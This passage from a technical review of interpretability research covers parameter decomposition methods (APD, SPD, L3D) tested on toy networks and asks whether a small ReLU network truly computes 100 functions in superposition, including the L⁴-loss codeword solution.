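The inserted matrix I does not change the computation, but a method prone to splitting could split it into one subcomponent per feature. A correct decomposition has one subcomponent for each column of W and rank(I) subcomponents for I. The total is 5 + 2 = 7 subcomponents for the small network and 40 + 10 = 50 for the larger one.

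SPD found exactly these numbers, and its remaining subcomponents were negligible. The pieces of I added up to the identity. For the columns of W, the direction score was 1.000 in both networks, and the size scores were 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives no scores for that failure and does not say whether APD split the identity or failed in another way. Splitting would be consistent with APD's loss, which never tests partial ablations.

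In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) repeated the test on the small network and again found the identity split into two pieces that were always active. They point out that the individual pieces have no meaning, because only their sum matters. For example, [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] add up to the identity, but so do [[1, −1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 1]]. Two runs of the method can therefore return different pieces and both be correct.

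Their experiments also show that the result depends on the inputs. When they ran SPD using only inputs in which feature 2 was active, it described the network correctly for that feature, but the parts of the encoder that read the other features could take any values because those features never appeared. SPD also left "dead" subcomponents with non-zero weights.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method looks only for the mechanisms the network uses on chosen target inputs. It also runs the network on ordinary inputs and assigns everything that isn't needed for the target inputs to a catch-all component. With feature 2 as the target, it found one subcomponent per matrix, and the one for the identity covered only the direction of feature 2. With features 1, 2 and 3 as targets, it recovered the whole identity. Nothing in the method favors finding a two-dimensional mechanism when the target is a single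 feature, even if the network has one.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen no feature splitting in any network they decomposed with SPD or its successor, including a language model.

### When separate mechanisms merge

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two mechanisms. If two columns of W were opposites, w and −w, the matrix w(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ would contain both mechanisms and still have rank one. SPD's importance penalty would be the same for this matrix as for two separate subcomponents when only one of the two features was active, and lower when both were. Neither score would detect the error, since both columns would match perfectly. The five-feature test cannot expose this error because a pentagon has no opposite corners.

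Bushnaq and colleagues give a more elaborate example, based on a construction from *Ping pong computation in superposition*. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21 without error, with exactly one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so each group's matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance penalty does not favor separating the circuits within a group, so the method could stop at eight subcomponents instead of 64.

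For this reason, their version for language models adds a penalty on subcomponents that are active often. The penalty for each use of a fully important subcomponent is log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times it is active in the batch. If each of eight circuits is active seven times, a subcomponent that merges them is active 56 times and has a penalty of log₂57 ≈ 5.8 per use, compared with log₂8 = 3 per use for eight separate subcomponents.

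The problem may partly remain. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents of a language model took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and the other when it pointed the opposite way. A subcomponent that merged two opposite columns would behave this way.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) applies a different method, L3D, to the same toy model. L3D decomposes gradients rather than weights. For each input, it uses the network's output on another randomly chosen input as a reference. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference. Weights that play no part in processing the input have a gradient of zero.

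L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks, and reconstructs each gradient from a few of them. L3D resembles a sparse autoencoder that works on gradients instead of activations. L3D's reconstruction error is the length of the part of the gradient it fails to reconstruct, divided by the length of the whole gradient.

On a network with 5 features in 2 dimensions, L3D found five subnetworks, each of which encoded and decoded one feature. Their directions were almost parallel to the true ones, but the reconstruction error was 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this error to interference on inputs with several active features and expect it to be lower in higher dimensions. The error measures something different from the scores for APD and SPD, so it is no basis for ranking the three methods.

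L3D's claim about the weights is also weaker. The subnetworks don't have to add up to the original network, their length is fixed at 1, and their sign is arbitrary, so they don't measure how much of the network each mechanism accounts for. Chrisman and colleagues tested the subnetworks by changing the network's weights along one subnetwork at a time. This mainly affected inputs containing the matching feature, with small effects where other features interfered with it. A large enough change switched the feature's computation off.

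### Does each weight serve only one mechanism?

Chrisman and colleagues also identify a limitation of the toy model that matters for APD and SPD as much as for L3D, which is that its mechanisms do not overlap even though its features do. In the five-feature network, W has ten weights and each mechanism uses its own two, so the mechanisms are perpendicular in parameter space, while neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart in the plane. Chrisman and colleagues think real networks are highly unlikely to be arranged this way, since perpendicular mechanisms would limit how many a network could hold.

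The test is therefore easier than the word "superposition" suggests. Cutting W into columns, with no training, scores 1.000 for both direction and size. It also passes the hidden-identity test, because the columns of I are two rank-one pieces that sum to I. It would fail on a separate decoder matrix, such as the one Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed, where the mechanisms are rows instead of columns.

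The result is still some evidence in SPD's favor, because SPD starts from random vectors and has no built-in information that the weights should be split by column. The test doesn't show whether SPD can correctly divide a single weight between several mechanisms.

To study that problem, Chrisman and colleagues built a toy model of circuit superposition. It has 10 inputs, 5 hidden dimensions and 10 outputs, and it learns to compute Ax, where A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Every input now affects every output, so the weights from the hidden dimensions to each output are used for all ten inputs, and the mechanisms overlap in parameter space.

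L3D divided this network into ten subnetworks with an error of 6.4%, and each subnetwork was strongly tied to one input. Chrisman and colleagues then multiplied the weights along the main path through each subnetwork to estimate the numbers in A. Up to a scale factor, the estimates matched the true values with r² = 0.92.

This is better evidence than the plain toy model provides, but its ground truth is less certain. The matrix A describes the task, which the network can only approximate. The network's five hidden dimensions limit the matrix it applies before the final ReLU to rank 5 at most, while a random 10 × 10 matrix such as A almost always has rank 10. Some of the remaining 8% may therefore be the network's error rather than L3D's.

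L3D did less well when the mechanisms were more complicated. In one network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five, so Chrisman and colleagues expected six subnetworks of rank 5. L3D found the groups when it had eight subnetworks, two of which went unused. Without the spare ones, training often got stuck. Subnetworks of rank 1 reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5, so reconstruction error was a poor guide to the true rank.

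Another network had four hidden layers and computed the squares of five inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, but its error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to a setting that allowed fewer than one active subnetwork per input on average.

APD and SPD need a comparable test with shared weights. Shi and colleagues note that a major aim of parameter decomposition is to separate a network's intended connections from interference, and that nobody has tested this where the interference is known. The columns of W can't provide this test, because interference arises only when W and Wᵀ act together. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a more demanding candidate, a trained network that spreads each function over a small set of shared neurons. The researchers who trained it have worked out how it computes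 its outputs and plan to use it as a ground truth for both methods.

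## What did parameter decomposition find in a network with more functions than neurons?

The toy model of superposition only stores and retrieves features. Braun and colleagues built the compressed computation model to test APD on a network that computes something new from its inputs. This model must calculate a separate nonlinear function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. They chose this design because networks trained on realistic tasks may often perform more computations than they have neurons.

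### The network and its task

Each of the 100 inputs is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so on average one feature is active. The target for each output is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

This doubles a positive input and leaves a negative one unchanged.

A fixed random matrix W_E assigns each feature a direction of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The 50 ReLU neurons read from this stream through the matrix W_in and add their results back through W_out. The transpose of W_E then reads off the 100 outputs:

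output = W_Eᵀ W_E x + W_Eᵀ W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

The first term bypasses the neurons and is already close to x. It would equal x if the feature directions were perpendicular, but random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03, so each output includes a small amount of the other inputs. The neurons only have to supply ReLU(x).

The naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute more functions than its neurons normally could. Braun and colleagues chose a 1,000-dimensional stream because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width, while narrower streams caused more interference.

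The network computes all 100 functions about equally well, but none exactly. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the matching output is about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues think this shortfall comes from training on squared error. Larger output weights would bring the matching output closer to 2, but they would also amplify the noise in the other outputs, and most of that noise comes from the neurons.

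### Which neurons compute which function?

Since several neurons share the work for each function, Braun and colleagues needed a way to measure each neuron's share. They define neuron n's contribution to function i as the product of two numbers, which are how strongly the neuron responds to input i and how strongly it affects output i:

contribution = (W_in W_E)ₙᵢ × (W_Eᵀ W_out)ᵢₙ

Suppose that only three neurons have anything to do with a function, with the following weights.

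| Neuron | Response to input | Effect on output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |

If the input is 1, only A and B are active, so the neurons add 0.64 and the output is 1.64. If the input is −1, only C is active. It adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the output is −0.94 instead of −1. In the naive solution, a single neuron would contribute 1 to its function and every other neuron would contribute nothing.

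The same formula gives a parameter component's contributions when it uses only that component's share of W_in and W_out. If a component is the mechanism for function i, its contributions should match the whole network's contributions for that function. Braun and colleagues did not expect a perfect match, because the whole network's contributions also include interference from the mechanisms of other functions.

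### What APD found

APD decomposed W_in and W_out together. It started with 130 components, so that 30 could become inactive. For each function, it found a component that used the same neurons as the original network. The match was good but not exact, and the components' contributions were generally too small.

Most of this shrinkage came from setting k to 1.28. This gives APD more than 500 spare activations in a typical batch of 2,048 inputs, so it spreads some functions over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a sizeable minority of functions, the same ones for which APD usually activated more components.

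To check whether the components were separate, the researchers removed half of them at random and measured how much the output differed from the original network's. In the "scrubbed" version, they always kept the components for the active inputs, and in the "anti-scrubbed" version, they always removed those components. They first tried this 10,000 times with input 42 set to 1 and every other input at 0. Removing unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output, while removing the component for input 42 had a large effect.

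Unlike APD's training, this test removes only some of the inactive components, so it would usually detect a decomposition that relied on a filler component.

On ordinary training inputs, the scrubbed errors were again much smaller than the anti-scrubbed ones. But each distribution of errors had two peaks instead of one, because some components also helped compute a second function. Suppose component A mainly computes function 7 but also helps with function 12. When feature 12 is active, the scrubbed test keeps the main component for function 12 but removes A about half the time. The error is low when A is kept and higher when it is removed. The anti-scrubbed test always removes the main component, and the error is lower when A is kept because A still computes part of function 12.

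APD therefore separated the functions mostly, but not completely. Braun and colleagues suggest that better settings, a different loss or restricting components to rank one would help. They tried the rank-one restriction on a two-layer version of the network, and it almost completely solved both spreading and double duty, even at k = 1.28.

### Two answers for the output weights

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that SPD split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. When one input was 0.75 and the others were 0, only the matching subcomponent of W_in was active. The subcomponents' contributions were much closer to the original network's than APD's were, with less shrinkage, and no subcomponent served more than one function.

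SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix in this experiment, so it could not have split W_in any further. Finding 100 is still informative because SPD could have rebuilt W_in, which has a rank of at most 50, from only 50 pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey later obtained the same 100 mechanisms for W_in. When they targeted only inputs 5, 10 and 15, their method found exactly the three matching subcomponents, which stayed inactive on other inputs. The targeted run took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition, and worked with as few as five available subcomponents.

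APD had split W_out into about 100 parts, roughly one per function, but SPD used 50 subcomponents, many of which were active whichever input was on. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets these subcomponents as a single component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix. On this view, W_out is like the identity matrix in the hidden-identity test, and carries all the neurons' activations back to the residual stream in one operation.

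The paper attributes APD's decomposition to a poor choice of k, and arithmetic supports this. If W_out is one component, APD must activate it on every input that has at least one active feature, which is 63% of inputs. It also needs one component for the W_in part of each active feature. The average is then 1.63 components per input, but k allowed only 1.28, so APD could not have found SPD's decomposition and still reproduced the output on every input. Setting k close to the number of active features makes sense only if each function has one component that covers both matrices, so APD's decomposition partly reflects an assumption its developers built into the settings.

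A larger k might not have been enough, because APD's simplicity loss penalises all 50 of the block's singular values whenever the block is active.

SPD's developers write that both possibilities had seemed open to them beforehand and that their decomposition "clearly finds the latter", meaning the single block. They had other reasons to prefer the single block, such as the closer match in the neurons' contributions and its agreement with a then unpublished theory of computation in superposition. But the answer for W_out had come from the method being tested, so this was no longer a test against known mechanisms.

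### Why W_out is harder to split than W_in

Both matrices have a rank of at most 50, but they read from different numbers of dimensions. W_in reads from 1,000 dimensions, so each of the 100 features can have a reading direction that is unaffected by the others. W_out reads from only 50 neurons, so the 100 activation patterns must overlap.

It is possible to calculate what this overlap costs. Let hᵢ be the activations of the 50 neurons when input i is 1 and the rest are 0. If W_out had one rank-one piece per function, piece i should write the correct result for that input, W_out hᵢ. The pieces would then have the form

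(W_out hᵢ) vᵢᵀ

where vᵢ is the direction that piece i reads. On its own input, the piece supplies a fraction vᵢ · hᵢ of the correct result. Suppose the pieces add up to W_out and its rank is 50. The matrices hᵢvᵢᵀ must then add up to the 50 × 50 identity. The diagonal entries of the identity sum to 50, and those of hᵢvᵢᵀ sum to vᵢ · hᵢ. The 100 fractions therefore add up to 50, so the average piece supplies only half of its own function's result.

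The other half has to come from pieces that belong to other functions. If SPD marks those pieces as unimportant, its random masks cut them to half strength on average, and about a quarter of the result is lost. An extra filler component would let each piece supply its full result, but the random masks would disrupt this too. Keeping all of W_out active avoids the error but requires 50 important subcomponents instead of one.

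Which option wins depends on β₃, the weight of the importance penalty. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* shows what happens as it changes:

| β₃ | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Several subcomponents active for each function | Not the main problem |
| As published | One subcomponent for each function | 50 subcomponents, read as one block |
| Too large | Importances fall far below 1 | About one subcomponent per function, with small importances for others |

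With a large enough β₃, SPD gives an answer for W_out that resembles APD's. The high reconstruction losses are one reason to reject that answer, even without knowing the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues' later fix for negative masks, which removed most of the extra splitting, also supports the single block. Even so, the number of mechanisms SPD finds in W_out depends partly on how much error researchers accept in exchange for a shorter description.

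### Functions spread over several layers

Real networks may spread one computation over several layers, so Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two MLP layers of 25, keeping the task the same. They gave APD 200 components, allowing for 100 to go unused. APD found components that matched individual functions and used neurons in both layers, but more components handled two functions than in the one-layer network.

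SPD also handled a three-layer version with 17 neurons per layer and 102 functions. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

| Layers | Neurons | Functions | Subcomponents available per matrix | SPD's result for the input weights | SPD's result for the output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 components | One block of rank 50 |
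| 2 | 25 + 25 | 100 | 400 | 100 components across both layers | One block of rank 50 across both layers |
| 3 | 17 + 17 + 17 | 102 | 500 | 102 components across all layers | One block of rank 51 across all layers |

SPD had far more subcomponents than it needed in the two larger experiments, so the match with the number of functions is more impressive there than in the one-layer network. However, the results depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions also tended to be slightly larger than those of the original network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* does not explain this, beyond suggesting that the settings may have been poor. The three-layer network did not show the same skew, but it needed larger importance networks, with 128 hidden neurons instead of 16.

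APD had to learn which weights in the two layers belong together, while the researchers grouped SPD's pieces by hand. SPD's result therefore shows only that it found pieces that can be grouped correctly.

The contribution scores are also incomplete in these deeper networks, because they treat every layer as if it read the embedded inputs directly. They leave out anything a later layer receives from an earlier layer's neurons, so they could match well even if a decomposition had misdescribed how the layers interact.

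The task hardly requires the layers to interact, since each function needs only one ReLU. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes mathematically how a network could run more small circuits than its width seems to allow, and finds that the largest errors do not appear until the second layer of computation. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the next layer carries them back as noise. That noise cannot occur in a toy network with a single computational layer. It could occur in the two- and three-layer networks, but they are not trained on a task in which one computation must use the result of another.

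### A hand-written test of APD

Braun and colleagues tested APD on another network with mechanisms spread over two layers, this time writing the weights by hand. The network has an input x between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which switches on one function of x. Each function is the sum of a sine and a cosine, and ten neurons approximate it with straight line segments. The output is the sum of the functions whose bits are on. Each neuron helps compute only one function, so the correct decomposition has four components and each weight belongs to exactly one of them.

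This should have been an easier case, because the functions do not share neurons. APD's output matched the network's almost perfectly, but its components were only approximately right. Some contained weights that do not exist in the original network, and in two cases part of a function's output weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes to the settings made the results much worse, and Braun and colleagues describe the published example as cherry-picked from many runs.

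They suspect that APD has trouble with hand-written weights, or that its simplicity loss discourages a component from having only a few weights in a layer. The mismatch is clear only because the mechanisms were already known. Someone who compared only the outputs would have concluded that APD had succeeded. SPD's published tests did not include this network.

### Did SPD explain only the easy half?

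Critics have objected that SPD separated the functions only where this was easy. The residual stream has ten times as many dimensions as there are features, and the feature directions are almost perpendicular. W_in can therefore be split into 100 pieces that each respond to one feature, as long as the directions are linearly independent and each of the 50 neurons can be driven independently by some mix of features. This would be true even if the weights in W_in were random. Multiplying W_in by the embedding matrix W_E also shows how each neuron responds to each feature, without any training.

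It is harder to see how W_out produces 100 usable outputs from 50 neurons. SPD found that the network uses the whole matrix, but that doesn't explain how the outputs for different functions stay separate.

The first half of this objection is slightly overstated. SPD started from random subcomponents and had to find the 100 feature directions itself. Nobody has the equivalent of W_E for the features inside a language model, so finding such directions would be useful there. But the objection is right that the result for W_in provides little evidence about how the network computes more functions than it has neurons.

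SPD's developers replied that the method should find a single block. They argued that in a network with a residual stream, it is often best to use W_out as one linear map, because a separate readout for each circuit adds a lot of noise for little benefit. If the network does use W_out this way, splitting it by function would add structure that isn't there. They had once assumed the opposite themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* credits Linda Linsefors, who corrected their earlier calculations of interference, with helping them interpret this network.

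The calculation above, in which the average piece supplies half of its function's result, supports their point about noise. The published theory supports it less directly, because *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which corrects errors in the earlier work, uses a construction with no residual stream. The paper says only that the results can be extended to networks with one if the circuits are embedded differently.

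*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a related network that has no residual connection and is trained to minimise the fourth power of the error. Its output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of its input matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. (A pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.) One rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the output weights, as one would expect of a single linear map. But the matrix also reads out each function along roughly the same neurons that encode it, which looks more like 100 separate readouts. Both descriptions fit the weights, so knowing the weights almost completely doesn't settle how many mechanisms they contain.

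The developers accepted that the original network was a poorer test than they had hoped, because Bhagat and colleagues had traced its advantage over the naive solution to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

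## Was that network computing in superposition?

The network was probably not computing in superposition, since its advantage over the naive solution came from an accident of its architecture. In July 2026 two researchers published a modified version that probably does. Telling the two cases apart requires some idea of what computation in superposition should look like inside a network.

### A sparse code over neurons

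*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out an example by hand. A network receives m inputs, each either 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at a time. It must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Giving every pair its own neuron takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.

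The alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are 1. The network computes the AND of inputs A and B by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If there are four such neurons and only A and B are 1, all four output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are 1, the only active neurons among the four are those that also connect to C. If one of them does, the average is 0.25 when it should be 0. With more neurons per pair, one accidental overlap changes the average less.

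This is a sparse code over neurons. Each function has its own small group of neurons, each neuron belongs to many groups, and any two groups share few neurons. You can tell which function is active from its group, but not from any single neuron.

Hänni and colleagues count the construction as successful only if every output is within some small error ε of the right answer on every allowed input. They prove that the number of neurons this takes grows only as log⁸m/ε². With ε and the unspecified constant both set to 1, the formula gives about 5 million neurons for 1,000 inputs, ten times as many as one neuron per pair, and the construction needs fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 10,000 inputs.

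Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable output weights could read all these ANDs off a wide enough layer with random weights. Being able to read a function off a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer learned to compute it during training.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from AND gates to whole small networks. Its construction copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of a large one and recovers the neuron's value by averaging the copies. The number of small networks that fit then grows with the number of weights in the large network, not just the number of neurons. The large network's weight vector is the sum of the small networks' weight vectors, as parameter decomposition assumes.

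Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* repaired it with a construction in which any two circuits share at most one neuron for each pair of their own neurons. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each circuit has d, and z circuits are active at once, the maximum number of circuits is roughly

T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

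ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved bounds on the neurons needed for logical tasks, and there too, as Shi and colleagues summarise the result, computing takes more width than storing the answers.

The corrected theory also needs large networks. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested it with hand-written circuits that rotate two-dimensional inputs. In the discussion below the post, the author reports that the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit, and D is the width of the large network. Superposition also requires the circuits to have more neurons in total than the large network (Td > D). To meet both conditions, the large network must be more than 250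 times as wide as each circuit. The author could not run networks large enough for much superposition on a laptop.

A toy network with 50 neurons is therefore far from the sizes the theory covers. But its task is easier, with one layer, one ReLU per function, and no requirement for high accuracy.

### The error of the naive solution

When the naive solution ignores a function whose input is x, the output is wrong by ReLU(x). This is zero for negative inputs, so the average squared error over inputs between −1 and 1 is

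½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6

The 50 functions with their own neurons have no error, so the average error over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network's error on the same scale was about 0.06.

A network could improve slightly on the naive solution by adding a constant to the ignored outputs. If each feature is active with probability p, the correct output averages p/4, and adding this amount reduces the squared error of an ignored function by a fraction 3p/8. At the 1% probability that Braun and colleagues used, the reduction is only 0.4%, which is too small to account for the result.

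The constant matters more when features are often active. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with features active more than about 20% of the time computed half the functions accurately and approximated a constant for the others. Networks trained on sparse inputs responded similarly for all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which made the two kinds of solution harder to tell apart.

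### The extra task in the residual stream

Bhagat and colleagues put the overlaps between the random feature directions into a matrix M:

M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The part of the output that bypasses the neurons is W_EᵀW_E x, which equals x − Mx. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply the difference:

ReLU(x) + Mx

This would be the intended task if M were zero, but M mixes the inputs. Suppose the directions of features 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.03. When input 1 is 1, the residual stream adds 0.03 to output 2, and the neurons should add −0.03 to cancel it. Each of the 100 outputs has 99 such corrections.

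Since the corrections are part of the target, Bhagat and colleagues could remove the residual stream and train a plain layer of 50 neurons to fit ReLU(x) + Mx. This layer reproduced the original results and let them vary M. A random symmetric M gave almost exactly the same errors as the original M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs.

They also trained networks on random matrices of different sizes, whose entries had standard deviations from 0 to 0.08. The error fell until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. In the original model, the entries of M also have a typical size of about 0.03.

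One possible defence of the original model was that M only helped training find a good solution, which the network could then use without M. To test this, they trained a network with M and then continued training it on clean targets. Its error immediately went back to the naive level.

### Why extra work lowered the error

Giving the neurons more to do reduces their error because, at least when one input is active at a time, 50 neurons cannot do the intended task any better than the naive solution does.

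When input i is 1 and the rest are 0, the layer's 50 neurons produce 50 numbers, which W_out turns into 100 outputs. The outputs for all 100 choices of i form the columns of a matrix with rank at most 50, while the correct matrix is the 100 × 100 identity. The identity has 100 singular values of 1, and a matrix of rank 50 can match only 50 of them, so the squared errors add up to at least 50, or 0.5 per input. The layer has no biases, so its errors scale with the input, and averaging over inputs between −1 and 1 divides this figure by 6, which gives 0.0833 again.

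With M included, the target matrix is I + M. The entries of M are small, but together they have a large effect in some directions. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues of M range from about −0.73 to 0.53. The target is therefore larger in some directions than in others, so the network can keep the 50 directions where it is largest and drop the other 50. The same calculation, including the negative inputs, gives a minimum error of about 0.057, close to the trained network's 0.06.

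For an input of 1, a layer that reached the minimum would add an average of 0.63 to the correct output, for a total of 1.63. Braun and colleagues measured about 1.6. The directions the layer keeps mix all 100 features, so it would also seem to compute every function about equally well, as the trained network did.

The weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and write to directions in the space spanned by M's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, or equivalently the top 50 singular directions of I + M. Without the ReLUs, the product W_out W_in preserves about 50 of these directions and greatly weakens the others. Its entries also correlate strongly with those of M.

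The individual weights are still unexplained, so the title of Bhagat and colleagues' paper includes the word "probably". The weights in W_in are mostly non-negative, and both matrices are sparse. Bhagat and colleagues tried to build a network with these properties without training, by factoring M into two matrices, one with no negative entries. Their network beat the naive solution over a range of noise levels, but it had a higher error than the trained network and its weights were less sparse.

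### Changing the loss

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, repaired the original model. Heimersheim had worked on both that model and the critique of it. They removed the residual connection, so that M = 0 and the target is just ReLU(x). Training on squared error still gave the naive solution, so they replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, known as the L⁴ loss.

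The effect of this change is easiest to see for an input of 1. The naive solution has an error of 0 for half the functions and 1 for the other half, so both its average squared error and its average fourth-power error are 0.5. Now consider a layer that spreads its 50 neurons evenly over the 100 functions. It can do no better than a total squared error of 0.5, and it could reach this with a correct output that is too small by 0.5 and 99 other outputs that are each wrong by about 0.05:

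| | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive solution, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even layer, correct output | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Even layer, 99 other outputs | 0.25 | about 0.001 |
| Even layer, total | 0.5 | about 0.06 |

Squared error does not favor the even layer, and when several inputs are active, sharing neurons causes extra interference. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes one large error much more than many small ones, so the even layer's loss is then about eight times lower.

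This is also closer to the theory's criterion. Hänni and colleagues require every output to be within ε of the right answer, and the naive solution fails completely on half of its functions. The way errors are counted can matter a great deal. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how many dimensions a stored vector needs for a layer to read every pairwise AND from it, with a separate output unit for each pair. When very few features are active, requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero takes twice as many dimensions as requiring all outputs to be right with probability approaching one, because rare inputs can cause many errors at once. Their choice of bias changes the number of dimensions by a further factor of four.

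Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the error was spread by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 functions' errors by their mean. If half the functions had no error and the rest had equal errors, this ratio would be 1. Training on squared error gave 0.999. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, so the even spread is not specific to the fourth power.

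An even spread isn't enough evidence by itself, since the original model also treated its functions about equally. The evidence is stronger here because M is zero, so the network cannot get its advantage by mixing inputs.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The input weights of the new network fall into two groups, most around −0.02 and the rest around 0.34. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords.

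If one feature is active with value 1, its codeword neurons have activations of about 0.34. All the other neurons receive about −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output weights then convert the pattern of active neurons back into a single feature. If the feature's value is −1, its codeword neurons are off and the others receive only about 0.02 each, so the output stays small.

To check that the codeword identifies the feature, they took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto another feature's codeword neurons, for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The largest output was always the second feature's. So the set of active neurons determines the feature, and their exact activations matter much less.

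Replacing the output weights with an exact scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights raised the loss by only 15%. Given the codewords, three numbers then specify the whole network: the input weight for neurons in a codeword, the input weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output weights.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
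| Trained codewords, every input weight fitted separately, pseudoinverse output | 1.05 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Naive solution with a constant added to ignored outputs | about 26 |
| Naive solution | about 28 |

The designed codewords do slightly better than the trained ones under the same three-number description. So which neurons the network uses for each feature seems to carry little information, as long as the codewords don't overlap much.

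This is close to the sparse code that Hänni and colleagues proposed, and it emerged from training without anyone building it in. The match is not exact, because their analysis concerns ANDs of binary inputs, while this network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs. Other tasks may lead to other solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, described dense circuits in a toy network trained on pairwise ANDs.

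### How accurate is the new network?

For a single positive input, the new network's output is about 0.81 times the correct value. This shortfall reduces interference in the other outputs.

The paper's plots show each function's squared error on positive inputs only. Ignoring a function then gives an error of 1/3 instead of 1/6, because the average no longer includes the negative inputs, for which zero is the right answer. A slope of 0.81 by itself gives an error of only 0.19²/3, or about 0.012.

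That figure leaves out the errors in the other outputs. The minimum total squared error of 0.5 for a single input of 1 applies to this network too, since it also has 50 neurons and no biases. The shortfall of 0.19 contributes about 0.04 of this total, so the other 99 outputs, which should be zero, must contribute at least 0.46, a typical error of at least 0.07 each. The network is therefore no better than the naive solution by total squared error on such inputs. Its advantage is that it gives a usable answer for all 100 functions.

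Whether that counts as computing 100 functions depends on how much error one accepts. This network clearly meets the usual definition of computation in superposition better than the original model does, because it shares neurons between functions and still responds correctly to each one without relying on a mixing matrix.

### What the three numbers leave out

The 13% gap between the three-number description and the trained network comes from the exact input and output weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim understand only partly. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, as one would expect if the smaller weights compensated for heavier use. This relationship accounts for about 67% of the variance in the large weights. But when they fitted weights to a designed code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost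 as much.

Replacing the output weights with a pseudoinverse after training increased the loss by 15%. A network trained from the start with an exact pseudoinverse for its output came within 5% of the original loss, so most of the 15% increase arose because the input weights had adapted to different output weights.

It is also unclear how far the solution extends beyond this network. With 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the error was again spread evenly, with a ratio of 0.06. The error was spread less evenly, with a ratio of 0.20, when the 100 features first passed through a 50-dimensional space. The researchers didn't look for codewords in either case.

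### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026, *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*) found a similar code at about the same time in a network with a different task. The network receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens and must give those tokens equal probability and all others almost none, so it has to detect which tokens are present, whatever their weights.

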